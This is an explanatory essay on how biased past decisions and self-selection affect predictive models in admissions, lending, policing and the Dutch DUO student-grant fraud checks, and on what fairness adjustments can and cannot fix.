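Past decisions can bias a model even if every input and every recorded outcome is correct. Suppose two groups of applicants are the same size, and half of each group is strong and half is weak. Strong applicants succeed with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 0.4, so the true success rate is 0.6 in both groups. Only an interviewer can tell who is strong, and nobody records it. In the past, the admissions officer accepted everyone from group 0 but only the strong applicants from group 1.

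The prediction for each group depends on what the developer uses as the label.

| Label | People in the training data | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decision, D | All applicants | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Success, Y | Accepted applicants | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Success, counting rejected applicants as failures, DY | All applicants | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| True success rate | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A model trained on past decisions gives group 1 a lower score than group 0, which is called bias inheritance. A model trained on the success of accepted applicants gives group 1 a higher score, which is called bias reversal. This happens because the second model's data on group 1 come only from strong applicants, whose results are not typical of the whole group. With a cut-off of 0.7, the first model would accept everyone from group 0 and nobody from group 1, and the second would do the opposite.

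The university could also discover one mistake more easily than the other. If it used the second model and accepted everyone from group 1, only 60 per cent would succeed, and the university would see from its new records that 0.8 was too high. If it used the first model, it would accept nobody from group 1 and learn nothing about how they would have done.

More records of the same kind from group 1 would give the same prediction, so the small number of records does not cause the reversal. Ceccon and colleagues also tried removing members of the disadvantaged group from the training data at random, unlike an officer who removes only the weak applicants. In most of their comparisons, removing even the whole group hardly changed the gap in how often the model recognised favourable outcomes.

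### Why more prejudice can lead to more favourable predictions

*Bias In, Bias Out?*, by the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth, proves a general version of bias reversal. Their main example is police searches. D = 1 means that an officer searched a pedestrian, Y = 1 means that the pedestrian was carrying contraband, and S = 1 means that the pedestrian is African American. The officer knows the recorded inputs Z, such as the time and place, but also notices behaviour U that never enters the data. He searches a pedestrian if

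E[Y | Z, S, U] ≥ c − τS,

where c is the cost of a search and τ is the strength of his prejudice. The officer judges the risk correctly but needs less suspicion to search an African American. Economists call this taste-based discrimination.

The developer has outcomes only for the searches, so the model estimates E[Y | Z, S, D = 1]. Let V = E[Y | Z, S, U] − E[Y | Z, S] be the additional risk that the officer can see and the model cannot. For African Americans the prediction is

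E[Y | Z, S = 1, D = 1] = E[Y | Z, S = 1] + E[V | Z, S = 1, D = 1].

The first term on the right is the true rate, and the second is the error from selection. The officer searches an African American only if V is at least c − τ − E[Y | Z, S = 1]. As τ rises, this threshold falls and he searches more people who were behaving normally. The average V among the people he searches therefore falls or stays the same, and so does their predicted risk. If τ is as large as c, he searches every African American, V averages zero and the prediction is correct. The predictions for white pedestrians do not change.

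In admissions and hiring, prejudice raises the threshold to c + τS, so fewer people from the group get in and those who do are more impressive. The interview example fits this version with c = 0.4 and τ = 0.2, where V is 0.2 for strong applicants and −0.2 for weak ones. Without prejudice, the officer would accept everyone and the prediction for group 1 would be 0.6. With prejudice, he accepts only the strong applicants, and the prediction rises to 0.8. More prejudice makes the predictions more favourable in both settings, but less accurate in admissions and more accurate in searches.

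Rambachan and Roth also prove that the predictions inherit the bias if the label is D or DY. They note that DY is a common label in some medical applications. Prejudice changes both labels directly, whereas with Y it changes only who is in the sample.

The theorem compares different degrees of prejudice against the same group. It does not show that the algorithm is fair, or that its average score is higher for that group than for others. It also assumes that the outcomes are accurate, which would be false if the police planted evidence.

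The result also assumes that the prejudiced officer can still tell who is promising or suspicious within each group. Rambachan and Roth show that it holds under certain random errors of judgement, but it need not hold under every kind of prejudice. Suppose the admissions officer had accepted half of group 1 by tossing a coin. The success rate of those accepted would be 0.6, and a model trained on their outcomes would be correct. If he had disliked confident applicants from group 1 and accepted only the weak ones, the model would predict 0.4 and reproduce the bias, even though it was trained on real outcomes.

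The model must also be able to distinguish the groups. Without the group as an input, the model in the interview example would predict the same success rate for everyone, about 0.67, which is the average among all accepted applicants. In less extreme cases, deleting the sensitive attribute can even reverse the effect. If prejudice leads the police to search more African Americans who resemble the typical white pedestrian in the data, the extra searches may lower the predicted risk of white pedestrians more than that of African Americans.

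Rambachan and Roth illustrated their theorem with records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which police made more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They used only the searches of African Americans and non-Hispanic white people. From half of these searches, they estimated how the probability of finding contraband depended on the recorded inputs, race and the officer's stated reason for the stop.

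They then used the other half to imitate officers with different degrees of prejudice. They discarded searches whose estimated probability was below a threshold, as if the police had never made them, and set a lower threshold for African Americans. They always kept half of the searches, but varied the share that were of African Americans from 80 to 95 per cent. Finally, they trained new models without the stated reasons for the stops.

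As the simulated prejudice increased, the model trained on contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while the models trained on D and DY placed more there. The simulation shows that the effect can appear with realistic inputs and a finite amount of data. But the simulation is not evidence that New York's officers behaved that way, because the researchers made the simulated officers follow almost the same rule as in the theorem.

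### Why a fairness adjustment can still fail

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion. They show that past prejudice can keep harming the same group even after a developer adjusts the algorithm to be fair. They focus on equal opportunity, the part of equalised odds that concerns people with the favourable outcome. For example, among applicants who would repay their loans, a bank must approve the same share of each group.

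A developer can try to achieve this by setting a different cut-off for each group. But the bank knows who repaid only among the people it accepted. Suppose its credit score is accurate and, in each of two groups, the applicants who would repay are split equally among scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80. In the past, the bank accepted everyone from group 0 but required a score of at least 70 from group 1.

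The bank now wants to approve, in each group, half of the people who would repay. According to its records, a cut-off of 70 achieves this in group 0. In group 1, the borrowers who repaid all had scores of 70 or 80, so the cut-off that approves half of them is 80. When the bank applies these rules to all applicants, it approves half of those who would repay in group 0 but only a quarter in group 1. Using the same cut-off of 70 for both groups would have treated them equally, so here the fairness adjustment creates the disparity.

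Kallus and Zhou call the remaining disparity residual unfairness and give a formula for it. For each group, let Δ be the share of recorded borrowers who repaid that falls below the group's cut-off, minus the same share among all applicants who would repay. The approval rate for group 0 exceeds that for group 1 by Δ₀ − Δ₁. In the example, Δ₀ is zero and Δ₁ is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

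A profit-seeking bank probably preferred high scores in both groups. Kallus and Zhou prove that residual unfairness can still arise if past selection raised scores much more in one group than in the other. They call this unequal treatment "disparate benefit of the doubt". In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the adjusted cut-off for the disadvantaged group was always higher than it would have been with data on everyone.

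They also used the New York police records to train a model to predict which suspects did not have a weapon, and adjusted it to be fair among the people the police had stopped. The table shows the share of innocent people the police would target if they followed this model.

| Group | Among people stopped | In the city's population |
|---|---|---|
| White, non-Hispanic | 11% | 11% |
| Black, non-Hispanic | 11% | 14% |
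| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |

A version that satisfied equalised odds among the people stopped had similar but smaller disparities in the wider population. However, the figures for the city are estimates, which Kallus and Zhou made by weighting the stops to match the city's population by race and police precinct. This assumes that, within each precinct and racial group, people whom the police never stopped would have had the same other characteristics as those they did stop. The assumption is hard to believe because those characteristics include the officers' reasons for suspicion, which do not exist for people who were simply walking home. The direction of the disparities is therefore more informative than their exact size.

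### Which assumptions separate the two results

The theorem of Rambachan and Roth is about errors in the score. These errors arise because past officials used information that the model does not have. In the main setting of Kallus and Zhou, officials used only recorded inputs, so the probability of repayment for people with the same inputs is the same whether or not the bank accepted them:

E[Y | Z, S, D = 1] = E[Y | Z, S].

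In that case V is always zero and there is no bias reversal. The unfairness comes from the next step, when the developer sets the cut-offs using an unrepresentative group of people.

Each invented example contains only one of the two problems. In the loan example, the scores are correct and the cut-offs are wrong. In the interview example, the scores are wrong, but everyone in a group has the same score. The developer could therefore satisfy equal opportunity only by accepting the same proportion of each group at random, which would satisfy it equally well among past students and new applicants.

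The two studies of New York treat officers' reasons for making a stop differently. Rambachan and Roth leave these reasons out of their final models to represent information that an officer sees but a developer does not. Kallus and Zhou include 30 indicators of them among the inputs. To judge the results, Rambachan and Roth ask how the predictions change as officers become more prejudiced, whereas Kallus and Zhou ask whether an adjusted model treats innocent people equally across the whole city.

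Which result is more relevant therefore depends on how the institution made its decisions and how it will use the model. Bias reversal is more likely if officials met people face to face and the developer does not account for this. Residual unfairness without any error in the score is more likely if a bank has long approved loans by formula and now sets separate cut-offs for each group. The two can also occur together, because Kallus and Zhou's argument about cut-offs applies even to a distorted score. Past prejudice might then raise both a group's scores and its cut-off, and the overall effect would be uncertain.

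If the bank has kept the applications it rejected, it can correct the cut-offs by giving more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. This works only if the bank based its decisions on recorded inputs alone. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that this condition can fail even at a bank that follows a strict formula, because applicants may turn down its loan for a better offer elsewhere. If more creditworthy applicants get better offers, the missing outcomes depend on the applicants' choices as well as the bank's.

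## Can people's choices themselves result from discrimination?

People often choose a school or career based partly on how they expect others to treat them afterwards. If a girl expects engineering firms to turn her down, an engineering degree is worth less to her, and she may study something else. The firms then see few qualified women among their applicants, and their records seem to justify the low expectations that discouraged her.

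Economists study this as a form of statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker who has nothing against a group treats its members differently because membership helps to predict something they cannot see. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, point out that research on fair algorithms usually takes people's qualifications as given. Theories of statistical discrimination often treat qualifications as investments, which people make or avoid depending on what they expect from the decision-maker. In some of these theories, two groups that start out identical end up different only because of what employers and workers believe about each other.

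### How a false belief becomes true

Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) presents the best-known model of this process. Each worker first decides whether to pay for training, which costs some people more than others. The employer sees each worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has trained. He then decides who gets a better job, in which trained workers make him money and untrained workers lose him money.

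A small invented version shows how the model works. The test has three possible results, and it is equally accurate for both groups.

| Test result | Trained workers | Untrained workers |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 0% |
| Unclear | 80% | 40% |
| Bad | 0% | 60% |

The better job is worth €10,000 to a worker. In both groups, workers' training costs are spread evenly between zero and €10,000. The employer gains as much from a trained worker as he loses from an untrained one, so he gives the job to anyone who is more likely than not to have trained.

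Suppose the employer believes that 60 per cent of group 0 have trained. Of every 100 workers in the group, he then expects 48 trained and 16 untrained workers to get an unclear result. A worker with an unclear result has therefore probably trained, so he accepts her. A trained worker is now certain to get the job, while an untrained one has a 40 per cent chance. Training raises the chance by 60 percentage points, which is worth €6,000, so the workers whose costs are below €6,000 train. They make up 60 per cent of the group, as the employer believed.

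Now suppose he believes that only 20 per cent of group 1 have trained. He expects 16 trained and 32 untrained workers to get an unclear result, so he rejects them all and accepts only people with a good result. Training then raises a worker's chance of being accepted from zero to 20 per cent, which is worth €2,000, so 20 per cent of the group train. This belief is correct too, but only because the employer acted on it. Any starting belief below one third would have led to the same 20 per cent.

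In the end, 76 per cent of group 0 and 4 per cent of group 1 get the better job, although the groups started out identical. In terms of the omitted-variable formula, the employer's own rule caused the groups to differ in a skill that he cannot see.

A model fitted to accurate records of which workers had trained would give an applicant with an unclear result a score of 0.75 in group 0 and 0.33 in group 1. Both predictions are right, but an employer who follows them will keep the gap in place. If he records outcomes only for the people he hires, he will have none for workers in group 1 with unclear results.

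If the groups were the same size, irrelevance in prediction would close the gap here. Without the group as an input, the score for an unclear result would be 0.57, so the employer would accept every applicant with an unclear result, and 60 per cent of each group would train in future. But if group 1 made up more than two thirds of the applicants, the common score would fall below one half. The employer would then reject every applicant with an unclear result, and training in group 0 would drop to 20 per cent, as in group 1.

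A small employer could not change this on his own by hiring workers in group 1 with unclear results. Only a third of them have trained, so he would lose money on them, and he hires too few people to affect how many train.

The employer also cannot tell from the records whether the groups really were identical. Suppose 20 per cent of group 1 could train for less than €2,000, but the rest would have to pay more than €6,000, perhaps because they live far from a college. The employer would have the same data, but accepting unclear results would not persuade anyone else to train.

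Coate and Loury proved that affirmative action might not end such stereotypes. Suppose a law requires the employer to hire the same share of each group. He might hire applicants with unclear results from both groups. Then 60 per cent of each group would train, and the stereotype would disappear. But if group 1 makes up less than a third of applicants, he might instead meet the quota by also hiring a third of the group 1 applicants with bad results. An untrained worker in group 1 would then have a 60 per cent chance of getting the job. Training would raise that chance by only 40 percentage points, so 40 per cent of the group would train. The employer would hire 76 per cent of each group and still correctly believe that group 1 was less qualified.

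### Is school type an explanation or a route?

In *Systemic Discrimination*, Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas define terms that help describe such cases. Total discrimination is the difference in treatment between equally qualified people from different groups. Direct discrimination is the part that arises because a decision-maker treats people differently by group even when everything else he sees about them is the same. Systemic discrimination is the rest, which arises because equally qualified people from different groups have different records.

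Suppose a university gives applicants 4 extra points for private schooling and 1 extra point for belonging to the ethnic majority. Among equally able applicants, 60 per cent of the majority and 20 per cent of the minority went to private schools, because those schools had turned minority children away. Majority applicants will score 2.6 points more on average, of which 1 point is direct discrimination and 4 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.6 points are systemic discrimination.

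A researcher who compared applicants from the same type of school would find only the one extra point that the majority receives. So would a researcher who sent the university pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name, a common test for discrimination. If the university then abolished the extra point, neither researcher would find a difference, but the gap of 1.6 points would remain.

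The size of systemic discrimination depends on what "equally qualified" means. If it means equal ability at age 11, systemic discrimination includes everything minority children lost when private schools rejected them. Defining it as equal knowledge at 18 excludes whatever the private schools taught, because that knowledge is part of the qualification.

There are good reasons to accept school type as an explanation for a gap. Some families prefer the local school, and the university did not decide whom the private schools admitted. Ignoring school type can also make scores less accurate, as it would for the English students with equal grades.

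People's choices are an innocent explanation for a gap between groups only if both groups had similar options and could expect similar rewards. The workers in group 1 made a sensible choice not to train, given the employer's rule. They rarely got the better job because they rarely trained, but this does not clear the employer of discrimination.

The disagreement is partly about two uses of school type. A university predicting test results has a reason to use it if it improves the predictions. An investigator looking for discrimination should report the gap with and without adjusting for school type, because the adjustment removes from the gap the effect of any discrimination that worked through schooling. To find out how much of the difference in schooling came from free choice, the investigator would need evidence about the choice itself, such as which children the private schools rejected.

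### The Dutch student grant

The Dutch government faced a similar question about type of education. Students in the Netherlands can get a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and some claimed it while living at home. From 2012 to June 2023 the education agency, DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs), used a risk score to decide whom to check.

The education minister described the system in a letter to parliament, *Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2024). Younger students and those who lived closer to their parents got higher scores. Scores were also highest for vocational students, lower for students at universities of applied sciences, and lowest for those at research universities. Nationality and origin were not inputs.

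DUO staff then worked down the list from the highest score and chose students for a home visit. They left out student houses, for example, and looked for students who had registered at a relative's address or lived with many people in a small space.

DUO did not use machine learning. It developed the criteria before 2012 in a pilot with municipalities and social investigators, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The minister accepted an outside inquiry's finding that nobody had properly justified the criteria at the time. The case is therefore evidence of the effects that education type can have as an input to a score, not of what a model learns from biased records.

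In June 2023 journalists reported that DUO checked students with a migration background strikingly often, and the minister stopped the risk-based checks. DUO held no data on students' origins, so Statistics Netherlands later supplied group totals covering more than 300,000 grant recipients. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by the foundation Algorithm Audit, analyses these totals. The table shows the likelihood of each event for students with a non-European migration background, divided by the likelihood for students of Dutch origin. The figures are for 2014, when the grant was still open to students at every level.

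| Event | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The score classified the student as high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
| Staff selected the student for a check, among those with a high-risk score | 5.5 |
| Staff selected the student for a check, among those with a low-risk score | 1.8 |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

The score was biased, and the manual selection made the bias much worse. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Their instructions could have had the same effect as prejudice, for instance by telling them not to select students who lived in student houses.

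The bias in the score came mainly from education and distance. Students with a non-European background were more likely to take vocational courses at the lowest levels and to live near their parents. According to the minister's letter, the adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to them on average, although those figures are not specific to students. Where to live is a choice influenced by custom, and the common choice to live near one's parents counted in DUO's score as grounds for suspicion.

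The criteria were also poor predictors. An analysis of DUO's checks on random samples of students in 2014 and 2017 found that age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance predicted misuse somewhat, but only at certain distances and only among students outside vocational education.

About 26,800 students received home visits between 2012 and 2023, according to the minister. Roughly a third of the visits found misuse. Students with a non-European background made up a large share of the cases found, but Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to excessive checking. The random samples were too small to show whether these students misused the grant more often.

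A model trained on the cases DUO found would have had the same label bias as one trained on arrests. If 5 per cent of students in each of two groups misuse the grant, and DUO visits a random 620 of every 10,000 students in one group and 100 of every 10,000 in the other, it will find about 31 cases per 10,000 students in the first group and 5 in the second. The model will learn that students in the first group are about six times as likely to misuse the grant, although the risk is the same in both groups.

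### What the Dutch authorities concluded

In March 2024 the minister concluded that the checks had involved indirect discrimination and apologised. In Dutch law, direct discrimination means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as origin. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral criterion that particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic, without an objective justification. Indirect discrimination is close to what Bohren and colleagues call systemic discrimination, but the legal definition does not require comparing equally qualified people.

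The data protection authority reached a similar conclusion in November 2024. It found no objective justification for the criteria and criticised DUO for never evaluating the algorithm, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). The authority also considered the use of the algorithm unlawful because it was discriminatory, according to the technology news site Computable.

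In an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), ministers called education type a legitimate criterion where it is relevant, as when an employer fills a job that requires a particular qualification. For fraud checks, they wanted a causal link between the risk and the specific type of education. They also acknowledged that unequal opportunities in education leave some groups over-represented on certain courses, so the criterion can discriminate indirectly.

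Education type is not itself a protected characteristic under the Dutch equal treatment act, but Amnesty International's *Netherlands*, a summary of its briefing on the case, describes the system as discriminating by both race and socio-economic status.

DUO's use of education type failed the government's test because education type predicted misuse too poorly. A criterion would be harder to judge if it predicted misuse well because earlier discrimination had affected who took which course. The government requires a causal link, which would rule out some such criteria, but others could pass because a course could also affect the risk directly, for example if its students had less money.

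In October 2024 a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because it had selected the student through indirect discrimination. The next minister expected other courts to agree. In the ministry's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, he announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks, for about 10,000 students. He set aside €61 million, including €14 million for administration. Some students who had deliberately misused the grant would also get their money back, which he called undesirable but legally unavoidable.

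In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for damages. According to the ministry's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), it will offer €500 to students who had a home visit but no penalty. It will offer those with a penalty €2,000 plus interest, or they can ask for an individual assessment. The ministry expects this to cost a further €80 million, about half of it for administration, and aims to finish in 2030.

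DUO has checked students at random since 2023. The minister argued in 2024 that random checks find less misuse than a good risk profile would and disturb more innocent students. But in 2026 a state commission advised the government to give up data-driven profiling and check either everyone or a random selection, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. Random checks also produce outcomes for a representative group of students, and DUO's earlier random samples exposed the weakness of its criteria. DUO is nevertheless working on a new detection system, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

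### When people respond to the algorithm

A student deciding whether to claim a grant honestly may weigh the chance of a check and the size of the fine. Penn and Patty (2026) use this idea in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* to re-examine a well-known conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity. Predictive parity requires that, among people who get a favourable decision, the same share of each group deserve it.

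Suppose an agency makes a favourable decision, such as not checking someone, for a share t of the people who follow the rules and a share q of those who do not. If a proportion p of a group follow the rules, the share of favourable decisions that are deserved is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)q).

Equalised odds requires an algorithm to select the same proportion of compliers in every group, and the same proportion of non-compliers. Suppose it selects 90 per cent of compliers and 50 per cent of non-compliers. In a group where half the people comply, 64 per cent of those selected will be compliers, but in a group where 16 per cent comply, only 26 per cent will be. Earlier impossibility theorems show that equalised odds conflicts with making this share equal across groups whenever compliance rates differ, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

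Those theorems assume that p is fixed. In Penn and Patty's model, people choose whether to comply, as workers in Coate and Loury's model choose whether to train. If a favourable decision is worth r to someone, complying gains her r(t − q) on average, and she complies if that gain is at least as large as her cost of complying. The agency can therefore change p by changing r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes, for example by increasing a fine or a benefit.

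They prove that some combination of a decision rule and stakes will always satisfy both criteria without discouraging either group from complying. In the proof, the agency first randomises some of its decisions to make t and q equal across groups, then sets the stakes for each group so that the same proportion comply. Once p, t and q are all equal across groups, the share of favourable decisions that are deserved is equal too.

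The drawback is that the same decision may have to be worth more to one group than to another. Penn and Patty give three examples in which the cost of complying follows a normal distribution. A person with a negative cost would comply without any incentive.

| Mean cost and standard deviation, group 0 | Mean cost and standard deviation, group 1 | Comply without incentives | Comply afterwards | Stakes |
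|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% and 16% | 50% of both | Different for each group |
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 50% and 16% | 84% of both | Equal |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and 1 | 50% and 84% | 16% of both | Equal, but compliance is penalised |

In the top row, costs are higher throughout group 1, so equal stakes would always leave it with lower compliance. In the middle row, a large enough reward brings both groups to the same level of compliance. In the bottom row, equal stakes work only if they discourage honesty, which few people would call fair. More generally, equal stakes can satisfy both criteria without discouraging compliance only if there is some cost, zero or higher, that the same proportion of each group falls below.

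Different stakes could mean a different fine for the same offence depending on a student's origin. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that rise with income, but they do not argue that it would be lawful or right. They present their decision rule to prove that a solution exists, not to recommend it. The version in the proof makes a favourable decision for half of the people who break the rules, which few agencies would accept.

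The theorem assumes that people know how the algorithm will treat them and can still change their behaviour. This is plausible for tax or benefit claims, but Penn and Patty exclude past crimes and medical diagnoses. A university applicant cannot change her school either, although the university's rule might influence families with younger children.

In the employer example, both groups have the same training costs, so he would not need different stakes for each. If he could credibly promise to accept unclear results from everyone, 60 per cent of each group would train. But an institution rarely knows whether two groups face the same costs. In Penn and Patty's model, only individuals observe their own costs, so an agency would have to infer them from how compliance changed when it altered its fines or benefits.

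## Does a model that only predicts need correcting for self-selection?

A university that only wants to forecast test results may not care why private-school pupils do better. In the earlier example, private-school pupils averaged 62 points and public-school pupils 53, although moving a pupil to a private school would have raised her score by only 4 points. If families choose schools the same way next year, the averages will again be 62 and 53, and a model that has learned the 9-point gap will forecast both correctly.

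A model that used the causal effect of 4 points would be less accurate. If half the applicants come from each type of school, its best forecasts are 59.5 for private-school pupils, which is 2.5 points too low, and 55.5 for public-school pupils, which is 2.5 points too high. The model with the 9-point gap has a mean squared error of 18.5, because it has no data on which pupils have strong support at home. Using the causal effect adds 2.5² = 6.25 to that error, making it about a third larger.

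The other 5 points of the gap help a forecaster because school type is evidence of how much support students get at home, and correcting for self-selection removes that information.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues defend pure prediction by comparing two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know how likely rain is. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether the dance causes rain.

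Let D be the decision, Y the outcome and π(D, Y) the payoff. The benefit of a small change in the decision is

dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂D).

The first term is the direct benefit. An umbrella is more useful in heavy rain, so calculating this term requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the benefit from changing Y, and calculating it requires the causal effect of D on Y. This term is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on the weather. The first term is zero for a rain dance, whose only possible benefit is to bring rain.

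Admission is an umbrella problem, one that requires only prediction, if the university wants people with high test results and its decision does not alter those results. The formula does not include the effect of private schooling because the university does not choose its applicants' schools.

A good forecast does not need accurate coefficients either. If a regression gives an input a weight of 4 with a standard error of 10, the estimate is mostly noise, and a smaller weight will probably predict better. Machine-learning methods often shrink weights in this way by minimising

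Σ(Y − f(Z, S))² + λR(f),

where R(f) is a penalty for large weights and λ is its strength. Developers choose λ by checking which value predicts best on data they left out of the fitting. The weight on school type in such a model may therefore be neither 9 nor 4.

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for patients who die soon afterwards. They trained a model on 3,305 inputs from the insurance records of 65,395 patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused them.

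Among all the patients, 4.2 per cent died in that period. When the researchers tested the model on other patients, about 24 per cent of those it ranked in the riskiest tenth died. They estimate that replacing this group with eligible people of typical risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, which together cost $158 million. But three quarters of the riskiest tenth survived the year. The policy would therefore also postpone about 38,500 operations for people who would have lived, and the forecast does not settle whether that is acceptable.

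### Pursuing fairness through the cut-off

Three of these economists and Ashesh Rambachan extended the argument to university admissions in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). They argue that a university wanting to admit more disadvantaged applicants should still build the most accurate predictor it can, with the sensitive attribute as an input, and then set a different cut-off for each group.

They reason that however many applicants the university admits from a group, it will get the best results by taking those with the highest expected results in that group. Its concern for equity therefore affects only how many people it admits from each group, which it can control through the cut-offs.

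Deleting the sensitive attribute can make the ranking within a group worse. Suppose an advanced maths course adds 8 points to a private-school pupil's expected result but only 2 points to a public-school pupil's, because public schools teach it badly. Three quarters of past applicants went to private schools, and grades and course choices were similar in both types of school. Without school type, a model will add 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 points for the course.

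Two public-school pupils apply. One has a grade of 75 and did not take the course, and the other has a grade of 70 and did. Their expected results are 75 and 72, but the model predicts 75 and 76.5. If the university has one place for a public-school pupil, it will choose the second, whose expected result is lower, and deleting school type will have helped no other public-school pupil.

The economists tested their argument on the survey of 1988 eighth-graders that Altonji and colleagues had used to study Catholic schools. They predicted college grades from information a college might have about applicants, and compared models with and without race as an input. For any given share of Black students among those admitted, the model that used race selected students who later got better grades.

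Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) similarly conclude in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* that a policymaker's preference for equity does not change how she should build the predictor. Their theoretical model allows many kinds of bias in the training data.

Centorrino and colleagues adjust the score, but in simple cases adjusting the cut-off has the same effect. Adding 9 points to every public-school applicant's score and admitting everyone who reaches 60 is the same as using a cut-off of 51 for public-school applicants and 60 for everyone else. But the university may also need the original forecast to plan extra teaching for new students, and the added points would hide who is likely to need it.

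The law may not allow separate cut-offs. The US Supreme Court effectively abolished affirmative action in college admissions in June 2023, and *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) explains that colleges must now remove race and ethnicity from the process. Colleges therefore cannot follow the economists' advice on race.

Cut-offs can depend on school type elsewhere. A 2012 law requires Brazil's federal universities to reserve half the places on every course for applicants who spent all three years of upper-secondary education in public schools. The universities are free and prestigious, and private schools are better than public ones on average, so the quota in effect lowers the cut-off for public-school pupils.

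### When the applicants change

The case for separate cut-offs assumes that the rule doesn't affect which type of school applicants attend, but families can switch to the type it favours. Mello (2021), in *Affirmative Action and the Choice of Schools*, compared Brazilian areas where the law forced universities to raise their quotas with areas where it changed little. Full exposure to the law raised the share of private-school pupils who moved to a public school after ninth grade by 4.7 percentage points, or 31 per cent.

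Most of these pupils came from poorer private schools with weaker results. If they were weaker than the average private-school pupil but stronger than the average public-school pupil, their moves would have raised the average at both types of school without anyone learning more. A model trained on earlier applicants would then have underestimated both groups.

The quota also changed who appears in the records. Mello, Melo and Santos (2026), in *Shifting Pathways*, found that participation in the national entrance exam rose by 5.1 per cent among the pupils the law was meant to help and fell by 2.6 per cent among others. A model trained on exam results from before and after the law would compare differently selected groups of pupils.

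Responses are sometimes smaller. From 1998, Texas guaranteed a place at a public university to pupils in the top tenth of their high school class. Cullen, Long and Reback (2013), in *Jockeying for position*, point out that pupils could improve their chances by choosing a school with weaker classmates. According to Mello's summary of their results, only 1.3 per cent of those with an opportunity to do this changed their choice of school, rising to 5.8 per cent among those who were also likely to want a place at a leading state university.

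Whether a forecaster should switch to the causal effect depends on how much the mix of pupils changes. Imagine 1,000 private-school pupils, 800 of whom have strong support at home, and 1,000 public-school pupils, 300 of whom do. The government then offers vouchers for private schooling, and only pupils without strong support use them. The table shows how much each model's mistakes about the group averages add to its mean squared error.

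| Pupils who move | New averages, private and public | Added error, 9-point gap | Added error, 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 and 53 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 200 | 60.7 and 53.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 59 and 57.5 | 11.25 | 1 |

The old forecast is still better after a small change, but the causal effect gives a much better forecast after a large one. That forecast is still imperfect because the average level of support in each type of school has also changed.

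The university could retrain its model once it had results for the new applicants, but it would have to make at least one round of decisions first. The applicant pool may also change with little warning. For example, in *The pandemic exodus*, Elacqua, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) study an unprecedented rise in demand for public schools in Peru in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### When the score decides who gets help

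A forecast is also the wrong guide if the institution wants to change the outcome. A charity that pays €9,000 to move a pupil to a private school might infer from the 9-point gap that each point costs €1,000. The pupil will gain only 4 points, so the real cost is €2,250 a point.

In this case, the charity needs to know the effect of the schooling it is paying for. A university that offers tutoring or reminders needs to know the effect of those, and knowing the effect of private schooling would not help it.

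Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied reminders for students to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 ran an experiment with 25,167 students at three community colleges. A random half got extra emails and text messages, which raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 per cent.

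The researchers then asked which students the university should remind if it could remind only half of them. Because reminders were assigned at random, they could estimate the result of each policy by comparing similar students who did and did not get reminders.

| Students who get a reminder | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
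| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated with a flexible model | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated with a simpler model | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked less well than choosing students at random. Many of them were probably so far from applying that a text message would not make a difference. Some had already dropped out, and reminders had a smaller effect on them.

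The simpler model assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor. If the factor is 1.5, a reminder raises a probability of 5 per cent to 7, 50 per cent to 60, and 95 per cent to 97. The model therefore favours students in the middle. Its advantage over the flexible model is uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

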